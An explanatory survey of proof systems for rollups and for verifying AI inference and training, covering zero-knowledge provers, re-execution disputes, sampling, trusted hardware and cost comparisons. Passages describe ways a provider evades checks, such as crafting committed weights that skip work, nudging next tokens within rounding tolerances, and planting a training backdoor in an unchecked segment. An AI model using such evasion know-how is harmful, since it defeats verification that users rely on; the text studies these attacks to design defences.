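But this is an argument for having several proof systems, one of which could use fraud proofs. Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* calls the mixture "an intermediary step towards full ZK proving". Succinct sells ZK proofs, though, and Base can meet the Stage 2 requirement without moving to full ZK proving. In Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, the route to Stage 2 is fraud proofs that anyone can submit. Neither Base nor Arbitrum has reached Stage 2 yet.

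### Reasons to stay with fraud proofs

Arbitrum One is the main example of a rollup that has kept fraud proofs. It holds about a third of all value on rollups and deployed a new interactive fraud-proof system as recently as 2025. Switching to validity proofs would mean paying to prove every batch, and its users can already withdraw quickly through liquidity providers. The soundness bugs of 2025 and 2026 and the warning about BN254 are further reasons to wait. An operator that keeps fraud proofs now can still adopt a cheaper and better-tested zero-knowledge proof system later.

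BOB went the other way, from ZK fraud proofs to a system run by approved parties, and had dropped off L2BEAT's list of rollups by October. Loopring and ZERO Network, which used validity proofs, had also left the list by then. Cryptured refers to users leaving Lisk, an optimistic OP Stack chain that was closing. Small chains with every kind of proof have disappeared, and lack of users is a more likely cause than the choice of proof.

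### Whether the industry is moving

Between May and October 2026, the share of total value held by rollups where a zero-knowledge proof could support a root or settle a dispute rose from 12% to 60%, almost entirely because of Base. The share held by rollups that require a validity proof before they accept a result stayed between 11% and 12%. The industry is therefore moving to zero-knowledge in the sense that more rollups accept such proofs in some role, but most still do not require one before accepting a result.

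Optimism's plans alone would raise the share only to about 18% at October's values, even if OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain all began to require validity proofs. For ZK rollups to hold most of the money by 2032, as Buterin's forecast implies, Base would probably have to require a validity proof for every root, or Arbitrum's token holders would have to vote to require one and other rollups would have to grow. Base's decision will probably depend mainly on the price of proofs.

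## Proving AI computations

Suppose Alice pays Dan for answers from a large language model. Dan could save money by sending some of her requests to a smaller model, and Alice would find this hard to detect from the text alone. A proof of inference lets her check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the procedure for running the model, W is its weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training), x is the prompt, r is a random seed and y is the reply. Dan commits to the weights in advance, and the proof shows that those weights produced this reply to this prompt. The seed matters because models usually generate text partly at random. If Dan could pick the seed, he could try many and send the reply he liked best, so Sable derives the seed from a number that Alice supplies.

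If the weights are public, Alice can compute the commitment from the published file, so she knows which model Dan used. If they are secret, she knows only that he used the model he committed to. He still can't switch models without changing the commitment.

### Turning a model into equations

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by matrices of weights, mixes information between tokens in a step called attention, and applies some non-linear functions. A zkVM could in principle prove this computation like any other program, but it would have to prove at least one processor instruction for every multiplication. Provers for large models instead use constraints designed for the network's operations.

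Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, and the result can change slightly depending on the order in which a chip adds them. A proof needs a function with one correct answer, so developers convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. At a scale of 16, 0.75 becomes 12 and 0.3125 becomes 5. Their product, 60, has a scale of 256, so the prover divides it by 16 and rounds down. The constraint is 60 = 16q + s, where q is the rounded result and s is the remainder. A separate check requires s to be between 0 and 15, so q must be 3. Without that check, the prover could choose any q and find an s to fit.

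The numbers must also stay smaller than the proof system's prime. Modulo 17, 60 equals 9, so Dan could claim one when the result was the other. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of that. Solberg therefore limits the intermediate values and proves that no equation can wrap around.

The conversion reduces accuracy somewhat. Solberg tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. On Wikipedia text, the integer version's most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. The proof covers only the integer version, so Dan has to serve that version.

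### Matrix products, lookups and weights

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Modulo 17, their product C has rows (2, 5) and (9, 16). To check it without doing the multiplication, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and mixes entries as in the sumcheck example, where a and b became a + r(b − a):

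- Mixing the rows of A with 2 gives (5, 6).
- Mixing the columns of B with 3 gives (8, 10).
- Mixing C in both ways gives 15.

The product of the first two results should equal the third, and it does, because 5·8 + 6·10 = 100 ≡ 15 (mod 17). If C had a false entry, the check would still pass for at most 33 of the 289 possible pairs of random numbers, and for a negligible share in a field of realistic size.

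For large matrices, the sum in the last step has thousands of terms, and the prover uses sumcheck to prove it. This leaves the verifier with one mixed value from A and one from B. If B contains weights, the prover opens the commitment to them. A is the output of an earlier step, so the prover must next prove the value from A. The proof therefore starts at the reply and works backwards to the prompt.

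This takes much less work than proving each multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes 69 billion multiplications, but each matrix has only 17 million entries, and the prover's extra work grows with the number of entries. In Sable, commitments, lookups and other constraints account for almost all of the prover's work.

Lookups handle the non-linear functions, such as softmax, which attention uses to turn a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Softmax needs exponentials, which are awkward to express as equations in a finite field. The developers instead compute a table of permitted inputs and outputs in advance, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

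A common method is LogUp. The prover combines each pair into a single number with the help of random coefficients. Say the table becomes 5, 9 and 12, and the prover looked up 9, 12 and 9. It commits to these lookups and to how often it used each row (0, 2 and 1 times). The verifier then picks a random number α, and the two sides must agree:

sum of 1/(α − v) over the lookups = sum of count/(α − v) over the table.

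With α = 14, both sides equal 6 modulo 17. In a large field, a value missing from the table would almost always make the two sides unequal. But if Dan used the same false value 17 times, its terms would add up to zero modulo 17 and the check would miss it. Sable has the same problem on a larger scale, since a proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups and the prime is only 2.1 billion. Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, each with its own counts.

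Dan commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment for every request. Opening it takes roughly the same time regardless of input length. In tests by Xia and colleagues on fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters, opening the weight commitment took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the commitments to intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the shorter input and 54.6 seconds for the longer one.

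### Why proving takes so much longer than running

Xia and colleagues give four causes, one of which is the arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they have units that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proof systems need numbers of at least 31 bits. Until very recently, provers running on GPUs did not use those units.

Another cause is the number of intermediate values. An ordinary run can discard most of them after use, but the prover has to account for every one. Sable's trace for 16,384 tokens has about 600 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, about 75 times as much space as the model's weights take at one byte each.

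The prover then has to commit to this data, which in hash-based systems means encoding and hashing it. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which a high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a single polynomial with 2^28 coefficients, only about 1.1 gigabytes of data, and prove it.

The last cause is moving data that doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. This took at most 8% of the proving time in Xia and colleagues' measurements, so it seems to affect whether a proof can run at all more than how fast it runs. One fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card. Sable avoids this limit by processing the model one layer at a time and recomputing values instead of storing them.

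No single improvement would remove the overhead of proving, because the slowest step varies. In the prover zkLLM, opening commitments took the most time for 1,024 tokens, and computing the intermediate values took the most for 2,048.

### What proofs of inference cost

zkLLM dates from 2024 and was an early prover built specifically for large language models. It took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens on an Nvidia A100. To estimate the overhead, count two operations per parameter and token, a multiplication and an addition:

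2 × 13 billion × 2,048 ≈ 53 trillion operations.

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At half that speed, which is realistic for a long prompt, the pass would take 0.34 seconds, so proving it took about 2,400 times as long as running it would.

Xia and colleagues tested a later public version on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one layer took 47.8 seconds, which they report as 249 times the plain computation. That implies a plain time of 0.19 seconds, but by the same count an A100 needs about that long to run all 32 layers. They probably compared proving one layer with running the whole model, in which case the real overhead was about 8,000 times. They also found that this version didn't tie the proof to the values of the weights, so the proof would still pass if someone changed them. The version was therefore useful for measuring overhead but wouldn't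 have caught Dan.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole replies at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 270M. Both rates are for single servers without GPUs, and spreading the work over several machines raised the throughput to 1,855 tokens a minute. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Xia and colleagues nearly reproduced one of the slower published results for Gemma, reaching 57 tokens a minute compared with the published 64. Both models are tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters in GPT-2 and 270 million in this version of Gemma.

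#### Attestable's claim

In August 2026, the start-up Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100. At two operations per parameter, that is 3.3 trillion operations of the model per second. An H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed does about 500 trillion, so the overhead would be about 150 instead of zkLLM's 2,400. (Attestable uses 8-bit matrix products, which an H100 can run twice as fast. Against that baseline, the overhead is about 300.)

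Attestable published little about how it did this. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company's technical post called the figures "alpha results", gave an input limit of 16,000 tokens, and said the system converts matrix products to integers but proves the non-linear steps in floating point. The post claimed 100 bits of security but did not name the proof system or give the parameters needed to check that claim. As of 12 August, nobody outside the company could rerun the benchmarks.

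The founders do have relevant experience. Two of the three worked at StarkWare, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. One of them, Shahar Papini, also co-wrote the paper that combined LogUp with the sumcheck-based protocol GKR, a method Sable uses.

#### Newer systems with public code

Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg describes how it proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

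Sable, whose code is also public, proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, for 6.4 cents. The last column of the table is the token rate times twice the number of parameters in use.

| System | Date | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Model operations proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 1 A100 | 2.6 | 0.07 trillion |
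| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2 | CPU server | 2.9 | 0.0007 trillion |
| DeepProve | 2026 | Gemma 3 270M | CPU server | 1.4 | 0.0008 trillion |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 1 H100 | 53 | 3.3 trillion |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 H100 | 111 | 3.6 trillion |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 2.8 trillion |

Two systems that anyone can inspect now run at about the speed Attestable reported, so that figure is believable. What noze found is still not enough to judge Attestable's security level.

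The token rates come from proofs that guarantee different things. By default, a FlashProve proof processes 1,024 tokens but checks only that the model would choose a particular next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if Dan cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply. Sable's proof covers every token, the sampling and where the reply ends.

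The overhead also depends on the baseline. Solberg puts Sable's overhead at 41 to 50 times, relative to computing the same tokens. But a model writes its reply one token at a time, which uses a GPU poorly, while the prover can process the finished text all at once. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512, Solberg's server takes about 20 seconds for a single user. At Sable's usual rate, the proof would take about 104 seconds, only five times as long. When the server handles 32 users together, it spends 2.4 seconds on each, and the ratio rises to about 43. A busy provider would therefore need dozens of proving GPUs for each GPU serving customers, unless it proved only some of its replies.

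#### Proving a random sample

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that an integer version of a model isn't the model companies serve. Song's system leaves the ordinary floating-point software running, records its intermediate values, and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within normal rounding error.

If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. With the default settings, Dan could get away with skipping just under half of the work. If he skipped half, 105 samples would miss it with probability 2^-105, which is small enough even if he makes 2^64 attempts. The verifier needs 691 samples to catch him skipping a tenth. Song considers the default adequate because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect most of the computation.

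Sampling should take less computation, but the prototype isn't fast yet. It took 450 seconds to produce a proof with a reduced number of samples for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while Sable takes 92.5 seconds for a model about 50 times the size.

### Proofs of training

Training repeats two passes many times, one to compute the model's output and one to work out how to change the weights. VeriLoRA, from 2026, proves low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. According to its developers' figures, collected by Xia and colleagues, proving each step on an A100 takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as running the step. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps takes nearly three days.

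Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and reported an overhead of 11,100 times. That overhead can't be right for a full step, because it would mean that an A100 ran the step in 23 milliseconds, and the first pass alone takes longer than that at the card's peak speed. At four operations per parameter per token, which covers both passes, a step takes about 0.37 seconds. This makes the overhead about 700 times, close to the published figure.

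Proving something about the finished model takes less computation than proving how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses, and the computation required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The estimated time for 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens is 131 seconds on an A100. This estimate adds up separate benchmarks of each operation on synthetic data, so a complete run might take longer. The proof doesn't show which data the developer used or whether the training followed the declared method.

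Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help governments verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. An inspector would also need a way to check that the company wasn't running unproven computations on other chips.

### Keeping the weights private

Checking Dan's answer by running the model again requires the weights and hardware powerful enough to use them. Dan may refuse to share the weights, since they are probably his company's most valuable asset. A validity proof lets Alice check his answer without them. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system designed to let providers prove inference without revealing a model's parameters. Alice also doesn't need a GPU. Checking Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on one processor core, though she would have to download 135 megabytes. Anyone else can repeat the check later without the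 weights.

Keeping a model's weights secret requires a proof that is actually zero-knowledge, a property most ZK rollups don't need. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, because each one reveals some entries of the encoded weights, and each entry gives an equation that the weights satisfy. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, so a company that published one proof a second would reveal its model in just over five hours. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million sequences at 24 per batch.

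A missing proof can also reveal information about the model's hidden values. If Dan serves the floating-point model but proves the integer version, the two will sometimes choose different words, and he won't be able to prove the reply he sent. Song points out that these mismatches depend on the hidden values, so someone who sends enough prompts and notes which replies lack proofs can learn about those values. Dan can avoid this by serving the integer version. For Sable, that means generating text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version when there are 32 users.

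Secret weights also allow a different kind of fraud. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that eliminate almost all of the work in most of the computation. The provider can then in effect run a much smaller model, and its proofs are still valid because it used the weights it committed to. An audit like the one in *zkLLMPoT* could expose this. Dan would have to prove that the committed model does well on the auditor's questions, and Alice could check that her replies come from the same committed model.

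## Checking AI computations by re-execution, and choosing a design

If a model's weights are public, Carol can check Dan's reply by running the model herself. Nobody has to produce a proof unless she gets a different reply, so fraud proofs avoid the heavy computation needed to produce validity proofs for AI. But rollups settle disputes on simple virtual machines that are far too slow to run a large model. Two honest parties can also run the same model on the same prompt and get different numbers.

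### Narrowing the dispute to one operator

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for AI disputes on Ethereum. According to the paper, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in a contract would use over 3 billion gas, 50 times the current limit for a whole block. Ordinary bisection would leave the contract with a single instruction to execute, but Dan and Carol would first have to run the whole model in the dispute machine, without a GPU. The machine also has only 4 GB of memory, and a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters needs about 26 GB.

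opML therefore searches in two stages, on the same principle as BoLD's levels. A neural network is a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications and softmax, that turn some arrays of numbers into others. Dan and Carol run the model on their normal hardware and bisect over the operators. Once they have found the first operator whose output they disagree about, they compile that operator alone for the dispute machine and bisect over its instructions. The machine loads data only when an instruction needs it, so the model never has to fit into the 4 GB.

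According to Conway and colleagues, opML can handle the LLaMA model on a PC with 32 GB of memory and no GPU. They give no measured times for a dispute, and the second stage may be slow. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that every write to the machine's memory still requires updating a Merkle tree, and that the machine can't work in parallel.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), whose authors mostly work at the company Gensyn, also covers training. Dan and Carol save checkpoints of the model at regular intervals and send the hashes to a referee, who may be the client. If their final models differ, the referee finds the first checkpoint where their hashes don't match. Both then re-run the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints at shorter and shorter intervals until they narrow the disagreement to a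 single training step.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, each side re-runs a twentieth of the training, then a four-hundredth and so on, or about 5.3% in total. With 100 checkpoints, the total falls to about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion 32-bit weights, storing a copy of the weights at each checkpoint takes 3.2 TB instead of 640 GB. Also saving the state of Adam, a common training algorithm, would triple the storage.

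Within the disputed step, each side sends a hash for every operator, committing itself to the operator's inputs, outputs and place in the graph. These hashes form the Merkle tree behind the checkpoint, so neither side can change its account between the two stages. If the two records differ on the structure of the graph, the referee checks the agreed model. If they differ on an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operator on which both sides agreed. The referee has to run an operator only when the two sides agree on its inputs but not its outputs. Running it takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

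The referee can do even less work, because each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum. The two sides can search for an entry they disagree about, and the referee then only has to multiply and add a few thousand numbers. A dispute protocol by Anchuri and colleagues bisects over individual neurons from the start. Their record of Llama-2-7B processing 64 tokens has about 50 million values, so the search would take 26 rounds.

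### Why honest runs disagree

These searches compare hashes, so they work only if honest parties compute exactly the same bits. Ordinary GPU software doesn't guarantee that. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads in a way that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is processing at once.

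In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of batch size by running the same models on the same three tokens in different batches and comparing the logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. The absolute differences summed to at most 10.9 over several hundred thousand scores. Changing the model had a much larger effect. The total was at least 471 after a single step of fine-tuning and at least 3,499 after converting the weights to 8 bits.

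Anyone who sees the scores can therefore tell an honest run from a substituted model, and Pal and colleagues suggest a cutoff between 15 and 20. Comparing hashes doesn't allow this, because a hash changes completely when one bit of the data does. A dispute between an honest Dan and an honest Carol would end at a harmless rounding difference, and one of them would lose a bond. Rounding can also change the text. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply continues from a different word.

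### Making every chip give the same answer

Verde includes a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions. Different threads can still compute different entries of a matrix product, but RepOps always adds the terms of each entry in the same order. The table shows how much longer models took with RepOps than with ordinary software, both using 32-bit numbers.

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
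|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

If two providers both run the 8-billion-parameter model this way, a reply takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs, which is still much less than a validity proof requires. But RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, and most companies serve models with 16 bits or fewer. An A100's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about a sixteenth of that for 16-bit arithmetic, so switching to 32 bits could slow these models far more than the table suggests. RepOps also works only for programs that run on a single GPU, which rules out the largest models.

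Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with an earlier method that computes in higher precision, rounds the results, and records the rounding decisions that could go either way. The earlier method adds only 20–40% to the training time of GPT-2, but training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 produces 18 MB of rounding records per step, or 1.8 TB over 100,000 steps.

Integers avoid the problem because their sum is the same in any order, as long as it doesn't overflow. opML uses fixed-point numbers partly for this reason. The integer model that Solberg built for validity proofs would also work for fraud proofs, and it runs only moderately slower than a standard 8-bit version. For inference, this looks like a better choice than RepOps if users accept a slightly different model. Training is harder to convert because it is more sensitive to low precision.

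### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to let Dan use ordinary GPU software and accept his result if it is close enough to Carol's. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets two limits on the error of each operator.

One limit is the worst-case rounding error in floating-point arithmetic. Each 32-bit addition has a relative error of at most u = 2^-24, so a sum of n numbers can be off by about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, that is 0.24. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, so a probabilistic bound that holds with more than 99.9% confidence is only 0.015.

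The other limit comes from measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's results differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For language models, these limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds.

Carol searches for the first operator where Dan's output differs from hers by more than the measured threshold. If his output there also exceeds the worst-case bound, he can't produce the proof the protocol requires, and he loses. If it is within that bound, a small committee re-runs the operator and votes. Carol then needs an honest majority on the committee, so one honest challenger is no longer enough.

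The settings that TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. A dispute about that model takes 13 rounds and 2.2 million gas, or about $6.50 at the prices used earlier, and the challenger has to do at most about as much computation as one more run of the model. But posting a result takes 226,000 gas, or 68 cents, far more than a typical reply costs to compute. To avoid paying this for every reply, a provider would have to post many replies under one hash or use a coordinator that isn't a blockchain.

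#### What a cheat can hide

Dan can't easily save money within these tolerances, since a smaller model or undeclared 8-bit weights usually produce much larger differences. But he could alter the model's next token by changing many values slightly, each within its tolerance. Yao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew all the tolerances. Under the strict worst-case bounds, the attack succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts on Qwen3-8B and 58.6% on BERT-large, an older language model. The probabilistic bounds reduced these rates to 2.4% and zero. Under the measured thresholds, the attack never succeeded.

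That result is weak evidence about close calls, because the attack had to promote a token drawn at random from a broad group. Even in the easiest group, the typical target on Qwen3-8B was about 18 points behind the leading token, and the attack closed about 2 points of that gap with the measured thresholds at their loosest setting. A 2-point shift wouldn't make the model output something absurd, but it would probably be enough to promote a runner-up with a seventh of the leader's probability. If a contract pays out when a model answers "yes", Dan might be able to turn a narrow "no" into a "yes".

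Yao and colleagues suggest settling near-ties by a rule fixed in advance, so that Dan can't choose the winner. This helps, but two honest parties could still disagree about whether the scores were close enough to count as a tie.

### Checking only part of the work

Carol can re-run just a random sample of the computation. Dan divides it into segments and commits to the state at the start and end of each before he learns which ones she will check. If he cheated on a fraction q of the segments, n random checks catch him with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, as with Song's sampled proofs.

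| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so sampling re-runs a smaller share of the computation as computations get longer. Sampling works well against a provider who cheats to save money, since saving much requires cheating often, but it works badly against someone who needs only one false segment, for example to plant a backdoor in a model during training. Choosing segments by a predictable rule is even riskier. Arun and colleagues describe an earlier method that re-runs the segments in which the weights changed most, and note that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on this kind of check.

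Somebody also has to be willing to check. If Dan never cheats, challengers earn nothing by checking, so they stop, and Dan can then profit by cheating. Conway and colleagues propose fining challengers who don't compute the result themselves. Dan first posts only a hash of his result. Each challenger hashes the result together with their own address, and those who get a low enough number must respond. Challengers therefore have to compute the result to find out whether they must respond.

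In Conway and colleagues' example, running the model costs $0.001, and a challenger has to respond one time in 1,000 or lose $1, so the expected fine equals the cost of running the model. The scheme costs $0.002 per request, which they consider very low, although it is twice the cost of running the model. The scheme also requires every honest party to get exactly the same bits, so it wouldn't work with TAO's tolerances.

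#### Sampling inside a single reply

In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the client checks a few of the calculations behind one reply. The server uses a Merkle tree to commit to the values of all the neurons. The client then picks a random neuron in the output layer, a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the prompt. For each neuron on this path, the server reveals all its input values and their weights. The client repeats the calculation and checks the weights against a commitment published in advance.

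Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while proving one with zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same PC. Checking took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB.

The check is fast, but its guarantee is weaker. It should catch a server that runs a noticeably different model and commits to that model's values. In the experiments, it distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version on every path tested, though their weights differ by only about 5%. The researchers also tried to forge passing values and failed on all of about 3.5 million paths, but a better method might succeed.

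If the server can make up any values, it could put a single false neuron in a layer of 4,096, and a random path would find it with a probability of only 1/4,096. A 50% chance of detection would take about 2,840 paths and nearly 10 GB of proofs, not much less than the 14 GB of a 16-bit copy of the model. The client also has to choose the path after the server commits, because Dan would need very few attempts to get past a Fiat–Shamir version.

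Pal and colleagues hide the test from the server. Alice inserts three test tokens at random places in her prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the other tokens, and sends everything in a form that the server can compute on but not read. She then compares the scores for the test tokens with values that a trusted party computed in advance. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the server has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing where the test tokens are. A server that skips the work for one random token goes undetected 97% of the time, but saves only about 1% of the computation.

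For one pass of Llama-2-7B, a version of this method is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof that Pal and colleagues compared it with. Most of the remaining overhead comes from keeping the prompt secret, so the method best suits users who want that secrecy anyway.

#### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run the model and sign the reply, so nobody has to re-run the computation or prove it. Allen and colleagues call this highly efficient, and the hardware can also keep the prompt and the weights private. But, as on Base, users have to trust the hardware and its operator. Yao and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes infer secrets from side effects such as power use, and that limited memory and computing capacity can slow the model down. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes combining such hardware with an optimistic rollup. The design is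 meant to address two drawbacks of opML. The challenge window typically lasts seven days, and a dispute requires reproducing the full run, which can expose users' prompts.

### Four cases

According to the earlier formula, validity proofs are cheaper when the proving overhead k is less than w + (pD + L − V)/E. The examples below omit the cost of disputes, pD, because disputes should be rare.

#### A small model that triggers a payment

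Suppose a contract pays an insurance claim if a model the size of GPT-2 approves it. At DeepProve's speed, proving 100 tokens takes about 34 seconds, which costs 2 cents on a server that rents for $2 an hour. If running the model takes a tenth of a second, proving takes about 350 times as long. Checking a Groth16 proof on Ethereum costs about 81 cents.

With fraud proofs, three challengers can re-run the model for almost nothing, but delaying a $10,000 payment for seven days costs $9.59 in interest. The break-even overhead is about 158,000, so a validity proof is much cheaper for a payment of this size. Fraud proofs are cheaper for payments below about $865. That threshold rises to about $16,000 if the contract avoids the BN254 curve by checking a STARK directly, which costs $15 or more.

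#### An open language model with many users

By Solberg's figures for a busy server, a reply takes 2.4 seconds of GPU time and its proof takes 104 seconds, about 43 times as long. At the same price per second, a reply costs 0.17 cents to compute and 7.2 cents to prove, or about $1,700 and $72,000 for a million replies. Users can read the replies immediately, so a delay in checking doesn't affect them. Proving is therefore cheaper than re-execution only if its overhead is lower than the number of re-runs, and an overhead of 43 is too high.

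Re-running a random 5% of the replies costs $83. These 50,000 checks would have a 99% chance of catching a provider who cheated on one reply in 10,000. Yao and colleagues show that a penalty deters cheating if it exceeds the amount saved divided by the chance of detection. Dan saves at most 0.17 cents on each false reply, so a penalty of 3.4 cents is enough. Random checks with this penalty don't protect Alice if Dan has a special reason to falsify one particular reply, but she could buy a proof of that reply for about 7 cents.

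#### A frontier training run

Suppose a training run takes three months and costs $500 million. Proving that fine-tuning was done correctly takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning itself, though that figure comes from much smaller models. At that rate, a proof of the training run would cost $500 billion, or take 250 years on the same hardware. One full re-run costs another $500 million. Even if a week's delay adds $50 million to that, a proof would cost less than the re-run only if it took less than 1.1 times the computation of the original run.

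Sampling is the only affordable option of the three. If the company divides the run into 10,000 segments of 13 minutes, each costs $50,000 to re-run. Checking 300 of them costs $15 million, or 3% of the budget, and has a 95% chance of catching a company that falsified 1% of the segments, but only a 3% chance if the company falsified a single segment.

The checker can start each segment from the company's own checkpoint, so rounding differences accumulate for only 13 minutes. But the company has to store all the checkpoints, which takes 120 PB for a model with a trillion parameters. Each checkpoint is about 12 TB, because it holds the parameters as 32-bit numbers along with the training algorithm's state. The checker also needs enough GPUs to hold the model. Neither Verde nor TAO has been shown to work at anything like this scale.

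#### A model with secret weights

If Dan keeps his weights secret, the public can't act as challengers. He could give an auditor a copy or produce validity proofs that hide the weights. With FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times, proving a reply like those in the previous example would cost 12 to 16 cents.

Suppose Dan serves a billion replies a year and has to account for a random 0.1% of them. Proofs would cost at most about $160,000, while an auditor could re-run the same million replies for $1,700. But giving the auditor a copy of the weights creates another way for them to leak. If the weights are worth $1 billion, proofs are the better choice once the auditor adds more than about 0.016 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. Dan could avoid handing over a copy by letting the auditor work inside his data centre, or he could use a TEE if his customers trust it.

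### Correct execution and true answers

At best, all these methods can show that the agreed program produced the reply from the agreed input, not that the reply is true or safe. If a model wrongly describes a drug as harmless, a proof of that reply is still valid. If the agreed training data contains a backdoor, training as agreed will reproduce it. The same limit applies to inputs. As Allen and colleagues explain, a blockchain service can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

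AI debate is a proposed way to judge the answer itself. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone decides which is right. As in a refereed dispute, a weak judge relies on two stronger opponents, who can narrow a large disagreement to one small claim. In a refereed dispute, a contract can settle that claim by executing one instruction, which has exactly one correct result. A person judging a debate may have to decide whether a study supports a conclusion, and can make a mistake or be misled. Arguments also have no agreed program that fixes their steps. Bisection will find a false step in any false computation, but an argument can reach a false conclusion through steps that each seem reasonable to the judge.
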